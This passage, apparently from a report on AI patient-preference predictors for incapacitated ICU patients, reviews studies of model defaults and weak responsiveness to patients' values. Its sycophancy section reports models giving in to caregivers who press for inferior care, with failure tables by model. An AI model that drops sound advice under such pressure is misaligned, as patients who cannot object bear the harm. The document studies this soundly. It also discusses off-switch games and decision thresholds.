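The largest possible shift is four points, so the models moved 13% to 27% of that distance. Basu's text gives 3% to 7%, which does not match the paper's formula. Statements about risk and length versus quality of life had the largest effects, averaging a little over one point. That is mildly reassuring for Dunne, whose decision is mostly about length and quality of life.

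A small shift is not always a mistake. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they think of natural remedies, and a model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point. The last column is better evidence of a problem because it counts only the eight statements that should have made treatment more or less aggressive. Gemini 3 Pro did not move in the expected direction for three of them. But there were only two cases, and the models' scores for their own advice may not match how a doctor would rate it.

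Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, recorded which of two medically reasonable options a model chose, rather than having the model score itself. In one test, they rewrote the sentences about values in each of 50 cases and gave the cases to three leading models. The models' choices changed 3% of the time when the original case was repeated, less than 9% when the sentences were reworded with the same meaning, and 23% when the meaning was reversed. The values clearly had some influence, but about three-quarters of the recommendations stayed the same after the reversal. Some should have, because other facts in the case still favoured the same option.

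The models' written explanations gave little sign of this. The models usually discussed the values on both sides before choosing. If Carol and Martin read such an explanation, they would see their father's independence mentioned but could not tell whether it had affected the advice.

Doctors often do no better. The American Medical Association article *Many ICU talks with family fall short on shared decision-making* reports that clinicians explicitly based their recommendations on the patient's values in only about 8% of the intensive care discussions in one study. Sviri and colleagues cite another study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records 30.2% of the time. A model that responds only partly to a patient's values might still improve on current practice. Testing this would require comparing doctors and models on the same patients.

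Basu also tried six changes to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Making the model score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, as did making it state its default leanings before and after reading the patient's preferences. Telling the model to list the patient's values first slightly reduced the average shift. Having a second prompt criticise the advice changed nothing, but Basu did not use the criticism to revise the advice. None of the improvements was statistically significant, and one extra shift out of eight could easily be chance.

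A small model fitted to a patient's own choices avoids this problem, because it calculates its recommendation from his weights. If Dunne's weight on avoiding daily help doubles, the predicted chance that he would refuse has to rise. This is another reason to use such a model for the arithmetic.

### Default values

When a patient's values have little effect, the model's defaults matter more. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 scored its advice 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro scored theirs. That gap is larger than the average effect of the patients' statements on any of the models. If scores are roughly comparable across models, a hospital's choice of software could affect Dunne's treatment more than his own views would. GPT-5.2 also scored its advice 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a hospital could not rely on a single label such as "cautious"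 or "aggressive" for each product.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that language models favoured justice, meaning the fair use of scarce resources, over any other value, a default that would be more troubling in a proxy. The study gave 208 cases about rare diseases to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In each case, the model had to choose between two defensible actions, which the researchers had labelled by the value they served: the patient's autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, or justice. When one action served justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, and all 11 favoured justice most. They mostly treated justice as equal distribution, which counts against spending a disproportionate share of the budget on one patient, even a very sick one.

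Weeks on a ventilator would cost a great deal and occupy an intensive care bed. A hospital may have to consider that, but it should say openly that the concern is its own. Under substituted judgment, a proxy tries to choose what Dunne would choose, and he might not care about the hospital's budget. If the proxy quietly counted the cost against treatment, his children would hear the hospital's interest presented as their father's wish.

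However, the study is better evidence about advice to committees than about proxies. In the researchers' analysis of three GPT models, 324 of the 357 responses to cases involving justice concerned a decision by a committee, and committees are supposed to consider fairness. The odds that these models would choose autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the decision belonged to an individual as when it belonged to a committee. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards whatever the named authority is expected to value. But the alternatives to autonomy also differed, because justice was rarely an option outside committee cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the decision-maker while keeping both options the same. When autonomy conflicted directly with benefit to the patient, the models consistently favoured autonomy, which suggests that the risk to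 Dunne lies mainly in cases that involve resources.

Zhao and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Chandak and colleagues did, from 25 American physicians who made the same 50 decisions as 12 models. To infer how much weight each gave to the four values, the researchers used a version of the logit model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, each w is the weight on a value, and each Δ, from −2 to 2, is how much better the first option serves that value than the second does. The researchers then converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

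Eight of the 12 models gave autonomy a share within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave it 6% to 13%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Every case stated what the patient or surrogate wanted, so a low share suggests that those wishes had little influence on the choice.

Converting the results into shares makes the difference in behaviour look larger than it is. Suppose a case sets autonomy directly against one other value, and the three values other than autonomy have equal weights. By the paper's formula, a 43.7% share for autonomy means choosing the option that respects it about 61% of the time, and a 6% share means doing so about 30% of the time. That is still a large difference for a patient whose wishes are at stake. The exact shares also depend on how the researchers labelled the options.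 When other physicians relabelled them, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained furthest from the physicians, but most models' rankings of the four values changed.

A typical model also gave the same answer to a typical case all ten times, while in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. If Dunne's children doubted a doctor's advice, they could ask another doctor. If they asked the same model again, it would probably repeat its first answer, and that consistency might make the answer seem more certain than it is. Asking a different model might help, since the models' values differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did.

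A hospital could easily check for defaults by running Dunne's case three times, once with his values, once with no values and once with the opposite values. If the model recommended the tracheostomy every time, the advice would not depend on what he wanted, and his family should treat it as the model's default recommendation for such cases.

### Giving way to the person asking

Language models often agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. When a model acts as a patient's proxy, the user is usually a relative, but the patient bears the consequences. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied this arrangement with simulated conversations about older adults, children and pets. They took a recommended course of care and an inferior alternative from clinical guidelines and professional reference material.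 Another model played a caregiver over five turns. In some conversations the caregiver asked neutral follow-up questions and in others kept asking for the inferior option, but the patient's medical facts never changed.

In one experiment, the researchers used 112 cases in which an older patient could plausibly have asked for advice in person. They counted only cases that a model had answered appropriately when first asked a neutral question, and recorded how many had received inappropriate advice by each turn. These are the averages across seven models when the patient's adult child was asking:

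| Turn | Neutral questions | Pressing for the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 44.7% |

Pressure from the caregiver had roughly tripled the failure rate by the fifth turn. The biggest increase came at the second turn, right after the caregiver replied to the first answer. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how medical models respond to forged evidence, notes that many models in earlier research also gave in at the first objections.

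Results varied widely between models. These are the failure rates by the fifth turn across all the eldercare cases that each model had at first answered appropriately:

| Model | Neutral questions | Pressing for the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 4.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.7% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.9% | 46.5% |
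| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.2% | 77.0% |

Muse Spark's low rate suggests that developers can largely prevent this failure. Kimi K2.5 failed nearly as often under neutral questioning, so its main problem was keeping its advice sound through a long conversation. These models are much newer than those in the studies of default values, but they are not the newest. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna only to judge the answers, so their results do not show how the GPT-6 family behaves as an adviser.

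A model can give in to a caregiver while still advising against the request. In one conversation, a parent wanted acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy four-month-old who often spat up milk. Claude Sonnet 5 advised against it and explained the risks. The parent reported no new symptoms but repeated that medicine was the only manageable option. The model explained the risks again, then offered to write the prescription. Practical difficulties were especially persuasive. Across all three kinds of patient, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 33.9% when the caregiver only stated a preference to 65.2% when the caregiver also stressed what was manageable. If Carol truthfully said that she could not look after her father at home, that would matter to the family's decision, but it would not be evidence of what he would choose.

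The automated judge may have exaggerated the effect of pressure. Two medical trainees reviewed 30 matched pairs of conversations, one neutral and one with pressure. One trainee found failures in 14 of the pressured conversations and the other in 13, close to the judge's 14. But each also found failures in eight of the neutral conversations, all of which the judge had passed. Pressure therefore raised the failure rate by 17 to 20 percentage points by the trainees' count and 47 by the judge's. Part of that difference comes from the sampling, since the researchers deliberately picked neutral conversations that the judge had passed. With only 30 pairs, the trainees' results are also too imprecise to rule out a very small effect.

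The study measured departures from good clinical care, whereas a proxy's task is to follow the patient's wishes. No guideline covers whether Dunne should have a tracheostomy. Models probably wouldn't hold firmer on such a question than on one with a documented answer, but researchers would need to test this with cases in which the patient's wishes are known and a relative argues against them.

Resisting every relative would be no better. If Carol reports a conversation that is new to the system, its estimate should change once. It should not change again if she repeats her father's remark or says how strongly she agrees with it. The caregivers in Mishra and colleagues' study added no medical facts, so nothing they said justified changing what counted as appropriate care.

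*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models fail to maintain what they know under social pressure in clinical conversations, and two methods that reduce it. Mishra and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in the children's cases. They told the models that the patient was the primary beneficiary and that warnings did not make an inappropriate treatment acceptable. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate under pressure fell from 64.8% to 48.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 37.3% to 34.5%, which could be due to chance.

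### When the patient cannot object

The models gave way to patients about as often as to caregivers. By the fifth turn, the failure rate was 45.3% when patients pressed for the inferior option and 44.7% when caregivers did. Relative to neutral questioning, the difference between patients and caregivers was 1.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Treating the two requests equally is a fault because they have different moral standing. A patient with capacity may refuse recommended care, and one who talks a model into bad advice has at least expressed a wish about their own body, whereas a relative who does so has expressed a wish about someone else's. Dunne also cannot interrupt to say that this is not what he wants, as a conscious patient who overheard the conversation could, so the model would have to raise his wishes itself. The models in the study asked about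 the patient's preferences, or recommended checking them, in only 2.4% of the final responses to neutral caregivers and 14.1% of those to caregivers who pressed.

Carol and Martin might each consult the same system at home and arrive at the hospital with opposite recommendations, both supposedly based on their father's values. Each would be more confident than before, but the doctors would have learned nothing about Dunne.

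Sycophancy also removes much of the benefit of a second opinion. Surrogates tend towards what they would want for themselves, and a model that favours the surrogate's view repeats that error. Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time and a model 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they will be right about 83% of the time. If the model merely follows the surrogate, they will always agree but be right only 68% of the time, and the family could not tell the difference from the agreement alone.

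One protection is to have the system estimate what the patient would choose, using the patient's records and answers, before any relative says what they want. Relatives could then add evidence, with a note of who supplied it, and the system would show how each addition changed the estimate. Developers could test this by entering the same evidence twice, once with a daughter asking to stop treatment and once with a son asking to continue. The two estimates should be the same.

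## How should a system act when the patient cannot correct it?

Systems that learn what people want usually depend on those people to correct them. A driver who dislikes a suggested route turns off it, which gives the navigation app evidence about her preferences. Walter Dunne cannot provide such evidence. If a system wrongly predicts that he would refuse the tracheostomy and his doctors stop the ventilator, he will die and nobody will learn of the mistake. If it wrongly predicts that he would accept, months may pass before he can object, if he ever can.

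### Learning from correction

The usual mathematical model of correction is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot share one payoff, set by the human's reward function, which scores each outcome by how much she wants it. The human knows this function, but the robot starts with only a probability for each function she might have, and revises those probabilities as it watches her. Because they share a payoff, both benefit when the robot learns what she wants, so it has a reason to learn and she has a reason to teach it. Sometimes she should even choose something slightly worse for herself because the robot can learn more from that choice.

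Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same idea to work out when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for an answer. Suppose the proposed action is to stop Dunne's ventilator, and score continuing as 0. Stopping scores +1 if he would refuse further treatment and −4 if he would want it, the same four-to-one weighting as before. With a 70% chance that he would refuse, the expected scores are:

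- Stop without asking: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5
- Continue without asking: 0
- Ask Dunne and do as he says: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Asking is better because Dunne would allow the ventilator to stop only when stopping was right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or harm.

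Later researchers have made the games much larger. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas most earlier work handled ten or fewer. But the person who knows the goal is still a player. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise defines the objective as something the human knows and the robot must learn from the human's actions.

### When relatives answer instead

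If the system asks Carol instead of her father, much of the benefit disappears. Suppose she is right 68% of the time, whichever way he would have chosen. Asking her and following her answer then scores 0.7 × 0.68 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.32 × 4, or about 0.09, compared with 0.7 for asking him. If she were right less than 63% of the time, the system would do better to continue treatment without asking anyone. If she answered purely for herself, saying "stop" half the time whatever he wanted, asking her would score −0.25.

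Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The toddler should not have an off switch, because pressing it would reveal almost nothing about whether the car was driving badly. Relatives know far more about a patient than a toddler knows about driving, but this argument supports deferring to them only to the extent that their answers reflect the patient's wishes. Relatives may also have a right to decide for other reasons, which the model leaves out.

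A system can also use a relative's answer as evidence to update its own estimate. If Carol independently says "stop", the chance that Dunne would refuse rises from 70% to the 83% calculated earlier, just past the 80% threshold for stopping. If Martin, equally accurate and independent, then says "continue", the chance falls back to 70%.

This treats Carol and Martin as witnesses to what their father wants. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that serves several people at once and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. That goal would be wrong here because it would produce a compromise between Dunne's children. But their warning about strategic behaviour still applies, since people who expect a machine to average their views have reason to exaggerate them. Fickinger and colleagues explored how far people exaggerate less when doing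 so means choosing a worse option for themselves, but a son who overstates his father's will to live doesn't have to make that choice.

Feedback from relatives after the event has a different flaw, which is that it depends partly on how the patient fared. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* reports on 748 people who had made life-support decisions for intensive care patients. Six months later, 27% had no regret, 54% had mild regret and 19% had moderate or strong regret. On a scale from 0 to 100, regret was about 10 points higher when the patient had died or become severely dependent. A system that learned from these ratings would learn to avoid decisions that turn out badly, including risks the patient would gladly have taken.

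### One refusal, several explanations

Without corrections, a system has only the patient's past behaviour and words. Suppose that last winter, struggling for breath, Dunne had pulled off an oxygen mask and told a nurse he wanted no more machines. At least three accounts fit:

| What he wanted | Why he refused | What he would say about the tracheostomy |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid a life on machines | He saw the mask as a step towards one | No |
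| To live, even with daily help | He panicked | Yes |
| To live, even with daily help | He wrongly believed that nobody comes off a breathing machine | Yes, once somebody had explained |

The entry in his medical record would be the same in all three cases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into what the person does. If π is the observed behaviour, an explanation fits whenever

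p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true. Dunne's behaviour is consistent even with longing for the mask, if his planner makes him do the opposite of what he wants. More observations cannot rule this out, because the same planner will fit them too.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not identify what that person wants. A reversed reward function paired with a reversed planner produces the same behaviour as the original pair, and takes hardly any more words or computer code to describe. Other absurd explanations, such as that Dunne wants nothing and just does what he does, are probably simpler than the true one. A sensible account has to specify when fear distorts his choices and by how much, which takes a lot of detail.

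We rule out the absurd explanations by making assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Nurses use them all the time. When a man tears off his mask in a panic, a nurse does not conclude that he wants to suffocate. A language model probably picks up many of the same assumptions from human writing. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a model could misread a patient by applying another culture's idea of a reasonable choice.

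False beliefs cause the same problem, and researchers can measure the effect for CPR. Suppose a 70-year-old man would accept CPR only if his chance of survival exceeded some minimum. He thinks 60% of people survive, and says yes. His answer shows that his minimum is below 60%, but not whether it is below 8%, which is closer to the true survival rate for a cardiac arrest outside hospital in Switzerland. In the Swiss survey by Meier and colleagues, people who thought survival more likely than not were 22 to 23 percentage points less likely to refuse CPR than people who knew the odds. People whose guess was moderately too high, between 26% and 50%, did not differ significantly from those who knew the odds.

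Economists have the same difficulty when they use what people buy or do to infer what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that choices alone cannot reveal both preferences and beliefs. An analyst who assumes the wrong beliefs can fit every past choice and still predict badly once circumstances change. That is a serious weakness in a system meant to predict what a man would say about long-term ventilation if he has never experienced it.

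One remedy is to change something and watch the response. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased user and an unbiased one can look identical to a passive observer, and that telling them apart requires intervention. A doctor can explain the true odds of CPR to a patient and ask again, though nobody can do this for Dunne now. Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most people, told the odds, declined CPR when asked again.

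Choices made after years of living with a disease are probably better evidence of a patient's wishes than those made in the first frightened weeks, because a newly diagnosed patient is still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can recover the preferences of someone who is still learning in some cases but not in others.

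When a patient can no longer communicate, the system should show how much its answer depends on the assumption. It might put the chance that Dunne would refuse at 70% if the mask incident expressed a settled view, and at 45% if it was panic. If the threshold for stopping treatment is 80%, treatment would continue either way, and his children need not settle what he meant. If the threshold is 60%, the decision would depend on what he meant.

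### Checking a prediction without the patient

Earp and colleagues give four reasons why nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient. There may be no record of what the patient thought. The patient cannot confirm the prediction while incapacitated, and a patient who dies will never be able to. A patient who recovers may give a different answer from the one they would have given before. Earp and colleagues rightly add that relatives' guesses are just as hard to check. Researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, each of which is closer to the real question in one way and further from it in another.

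The easiest substitute is the usual test, in which people with capacity answer questions about imagined illnesses. Researchers can recruit thousands of them, but their answers are a weak point of the test. In *The attitudes about life-sustaining treatment among cardiac surgery ICU patients*, between 8.1% and 65.7% of patients, depending on the treatment, had never thought about receiving it. Researchers who offered these patients only "yes" and "no" would have recorded preferences formed on the spot, and then marked a system wrong for failing to predict them.

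People may also misjudge how they would feel. The systematic review *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as ventilation in their present health, but fewer would accept them if they imagined being dependent or terminally ill. They may be right that they would feel differently, but many of them were already in a condition that a healthier person might have called unacceptable. Scenario tests can therefore show that a system predicts what people say beforehand, but not whether it predicts what they would say once ill.

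Earp and colleagues propose a better test, which compares predictions from older records with what patients say shortly before they lose capacity, when they face a real illness and real options. But the test needs many participants. If one in ten patients admitted with worsening lung disease lost capacity during their stay, researchers would have to question 2,000 to get 200 usable cases, and an accuracy of 70% in that group would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The sample would also leave out anyone who, like Dunne, arrived unconscious. And a breathless patient's answer may reflect fear, which is the same problem as with the oxygen mask.

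Interviews after recovery are the only way to hear from people who know what the treatment was like. Bondy, Tapia and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Repeat Intubation Following Mechanical Ventilation*, telephoned 27 people who had been on a ventilator. Twenty-one would accept it again if necessary, three would not, and three were unsure. But 12 of the 27 remembered nothing of their time on the ventilator, so their answers may have been based more on being alive than on what ventilation was like.

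The larger problem is that the results leave out patients who died or did not return a questionnaire. In *Quality of life in the over-80-year-old medical patient following intensive care*, 24 of 25 former patients believed that admission had been in their best interest. The study started with 261 admissions. Only 148 ended with the patient leaving hospital alive, 81 patients were still living at the time of the study, and 27 returned a questionnaire. The 96% approval therefore comes from a group about a tenth the size of the original one.

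*Quality of life in patients aged 80 or over after ICU discharge* reports that 68.9% of the original group had died a year after treatment, and that 78% of the survivors whom researchers evaluated would agree to another admission. If those evaluated were representative of all survivors, roughly 24% of everyone treated was alive and would agree. We don't know what the patients who died would have said, so the true share of all treated patients who would agree could be anywhere from 24% to 93%.

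A system that learned from such interviews would increasingly favour treatment. Most of its feedback would come from people who had survived because of treatment and were glad of it. It would get no feedback from patients who died after weeks of treatment they would have refused, or from those whose treatment stopped too soon.

Survivors also know the outcome, but the decision has to be made before anyone does. A better question is what chance of survival would make someone willing to go through intensive care again. Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026) asked 26 former intensive care patients this in *Intensive care decision-making, survival and dying well*. The median answer was 30%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 50% and the full range from 1% to 90%. One person would not accept it at any odds.

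Even when patients give a clear answer after recovery, it remains an open question whether their view then or their view during treatment should count. One of those patients remembered begging a nurse to turn the machine off because of the pain. Many described the experience as transformative, and if it permanently changed their values, their later views would be poor evidence of their earlier ones.

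No single substitute is good enough, but they fail in different ways. A system that did well on scenarios, on wishes recorded just before incapacity and on survivors' stated odds would deserve more trust than one that scored higher on scenarios alone.

### How stable are treatment preferences?

All of these tests assume that patients have a steady preference to predict. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies in which a total of 5,711 patients were asked about their goals or treatment wishes between two and seven times. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their answer at least once. Answers often changed along with patients' health, mood or understanding of their prognosis. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive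 treatment.

That measure exaggerates how unstable patients' wishes are, because Murali and colleagues counted any change during a study, and studies that asked more often found more change. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients whose answers changed. If people give their usual answer 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, and otherwise slip at random, 18% will appear to change their views when asked twice and 52% when asked seven times, even though nobody's view has changed.

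Some preferences are steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important six goals were to them. At least 80% gave stable ratings for comfort, independence and three other goals, but only 61% did for extending life. A decision about a ventilator depends most on that goal, the least stable of the six. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found that most such research had studied white people living at home in North America or Europe, so less is known about how steady preferences are in other groups.

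Instability limits how accurate any predictor can appear. If c is the chance that a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question, and r is the chance that two of their answers match, then

r = c² + (1 − c)², so c = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If 80% of patients give the same answer twice, c is about 89%, so even a system that knew every patient's settled view would score only about 89%. It would score less if some patients were much more consistent than others. But this assumes that the mismatches are slips. If the other 20% had changed their minds, and nothing in their records showed it, a system that knew every patient's old view would match only 80% of the new ones.

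Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking patients whose first two answers differed the same question a third time. The third answers would match the first about as often as the second if the patients had made random mistakes, but would mostly match the second if they had changed their minds. Every accuracy test should include such repeated questions. A system with 75% accuracy might be close to the limit on one question and far below it on another, and a system that scored 97% where the limit was 89% would probably have had access to the answers.

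### When should the system favour treatment?

An imperfect estimate can still guide a decision. Let p be the chance that the patient wants treatment, L_u the loss from giving unwanted treatment, and L_w the loss from withholding wanted treatment. Treating is a mistake only if the patient does not want it, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L_u. Withholding is a mistake only if the patient does, so its expected loss is pL_w. Treatment has the lower expected loss when

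(1 − p)L_u < pL_w

which rearranges to

p > L_u / (L_u + L_w)

If L_u is 1 and L_w is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, which is equivalent to the earlier 80% threshold for stopping. Dunne's p is 30%, so continuing has an expected loss of 0.7 and stopping has one of 1.2. The system should therefore favour the tracheostomy, even though he would probably refuse it.

The rule needs only one value of p, even when the system is unsure of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a version of the assistance game in which the robot first learns from the human and then has to act alone. Once it can observe nothing more, the robot does best by acting on the average of its beliefs. Its uncertainty would make a difference only if somebody could still reduce it. If Dunne's p is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the system should act as though it were 30%.

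### Who sets the losses?

The survivors' answers show why no hospital could choose one pair of losses for everybody. Someone who would accept intensive care only if the chance of survival were at least 30% implicitly values surviving at about 3.3 times the burden of treatment (1/0.3). For the middle half of Donaldson and colleagues' participants, that ratio runs from 2 to 20. It differs slightly from L_w/L_u, which compares two mistakes, but the two ratios probably vary for the same reasons. One participant, a firefighter with young sons, would have accepted odds of one in a hundred to see them again, and thought a 65-year-old who had lived his life would want better odds.

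The losses are therefore the patient's to decide, just as the preference is, and the best time to ask about them is while the patient can answer. A doctor could ask, "If we had to guess, which mistake would you rather we made?" Many people could answer that more easily than a question about tracheostomies. Inferring the losses from old messages is a poor alternative, because it relies on the same assumptions about fear and error as inferring the preference, so one wrong assumption could distort both.

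Nobody asked Dunne how he would weigh the two errors, so his children and doctors will have to judge on his behalf. At a p of 30%, the two options are equally bad when L_w is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times L_u. The system therefore doesn't need an exact figure from them. It can ask whether, by Dunne's values, wrongly letting him die would be more or less than about twice as bad as wrongly keeping him on the ventilator. If Carol and Martin both say "much more", their disagreement about the prediction no longer matters. If the finality of death is already part of the reason for choosing four to one, they should not add a further margin for safety, because that would count it twice.

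### Trying treatment for a fixed time

Dunne's doctors have a third option, a time-limited trial. *Admission to intensive care* describes this as an agreement between the doctors and the patient or family to give treatment for a set period, then continue it if the patient has responded or withdraw it if it is failing. The period gives doctors time to make a firmer prognosis and relatives time to think.

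Suppose two more weeks would show whether Dunne's lungs were recovering, and the two results are equally likely. The chance that he would want to go on is 50% if they are recovering and 10% if they are not. With the threshold at 20%, the doctors would continue after a good result, for an expected loss of 0.5, and stop after a bad one, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The average is 0.45. They must also add the burden of two more weeks on the ventilator if they then stop. If that burden is 0.2, it adds 0.1 to the average, because it arises half the time.

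| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Stop now | 1.20 |
| Commit to months of ventilation | 0.70 |
| Two-week trial, then decide | 0.55 |

The trial is the better choice here because its result would change the decision. If Dunne would almost certainly have refused treatment even with recovering lungs, the trial would only add two weeks of treatment he did not want.

Those weeks could be very unpleasant, even for someone who looks asleep. Of 25 former patients who completed a questionnaire for Donaldson and colleagues, 22 remembered delusions, 19 nightmares and 13 pain. In *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* (2021), Donaldson had already questioned time-limited trials for patients unlikely to survive. The objection is strong where doctors start a trial mainly to put off a hard conversation, but weaker for a man with a one in three chance of getting home, provided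 everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as failure.

A trial also requires a different kind of prediction. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing designs for producing a few general preferences, as an advance directive does, whatever the setting or the stage of the illness. Dunne's doctors need one estimate for the next two weeks and another for each possible result of the trial, so a single answer to "would he want life support?" would not help them plan it. Dunne might also wake up enough during the trial to be asked, an advantage the table leaves out.

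### When should the system abstain?

A system should not stay silent just because its probability is near 50%. That figure may accurately reflect mixed evidence, and the decision rule can use it. But a system that recommends treatments should sometimes give its estimate and leave the recommendation to others. Suppose again that relatives are right 68% of the time, and that wrongly withholding treatment is four times as bad as wrongly giving it. Leaving the choice to relatives has a lower expected loss than the system's own best choice whenever p is between about 11% and 35%. Dunne's 30% falls inside that range. The range would shrink if the system could use the relatives' answers as evidence, or if relatives were less accurate.

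Abstention goes further and means giving no prediction because the evidence is too weak. One sign of weak evidence is that the estimate hardly changes when the patient's own records are removed, which means the system is describing people in general and should make that clear. Another is a case unlike any in the system's tests, such as a rare illness or a patient from a group barely represented in them. A third is an estimate that crosses the threshold depending on whether an old refusal is read as a sign of the patient's values or of panic. The system should also abstain if the records suggest that the patient had never formed a view, since a confident figure would give the family a made-up wish to follow.

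Dunne stays on the ventilator while the system abstains, so abstaining in practice favours treatment. An abstaining system should therefore tell the family what information is missing and whether anyone could supply it. For example, it could say that it made no prediction because the records contain nothing about dependence or long-term treatment. That would at least prompt Carol to look for the friend who drove her father home from the nursing home.

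Developers could also use abstention to make their results look better. Suppose a system answers for 60 patients out of 100 and is right about 51 of them. Its accuracy on those 60 is 85%, but the other 40 families got no help, and theirs may have been the hardest cases. Developers should report both accuracy and how often the system abstains, overall and for each group of patients. Otherwise a system could look fair simply because it rarely answered for the patients whose wishes it was worst at inferring.

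## What if the patient still shows wishes, or has changed?

Before doctors use a prediction in place of a patient's own answer, they should make sure that the patient cannot give one. Walter Dunne might wake during a trial of ventilation and be able to nod, point or write despite the tube in his throat. Severe brain injury makes this harder to check, because a patient may understand speech but be unable to move in reply. Other patients can speak, but what they seem to want now conflicts with what they asked for earlier.

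### Hidden awareness

Doctors normally test for awareness by asking the patient to do something, such as squeeze a hand. Brain recordings can show whether a patient is responding to instructions without moving. The patient hears an instruction such as "imagine playing tennis" while a machine records blood flow in the brain (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI) or electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). If the expected activity starts and stops with the instructions, the patient has probably heard, understood and obeyed them. Many researchers call this condition cognitive motor dissociation, though the expert panel in *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025) preferred "covert awareness".

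*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the condition. Of 241 adults with brain injuries at six research centres who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Only 43 of the 112 patients (38%) who visibly followed commands passed the same tests, so the tests miss many people who are aware. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed a scan and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

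The test can also detect a response where there is none. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published methods of analysing EEG and ran them on recordings of patients who had received no command. Three of the methods wrongly found a response in 14% to 23% of patients, and the other seven in at most 6.9%. With one method, the rate rose from 14.1% after one run to 62.9% when a response in any of seven runs counted. These rates do not cover patients who hear a command and fail to follow it, and the rebuilt methods may differ from those that laboratories use. The researchers' correction to one method cut its false-positive rate from 22.9% to 0.8% in new patients, and the corrected method still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients imagined a movement.

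The true share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands could therefore be higher or lower than 25%. Let *p* be that share, *s* the chance that such a patient passes, and *f* the chance that any other patient passes by mistake. Then

share who pass = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

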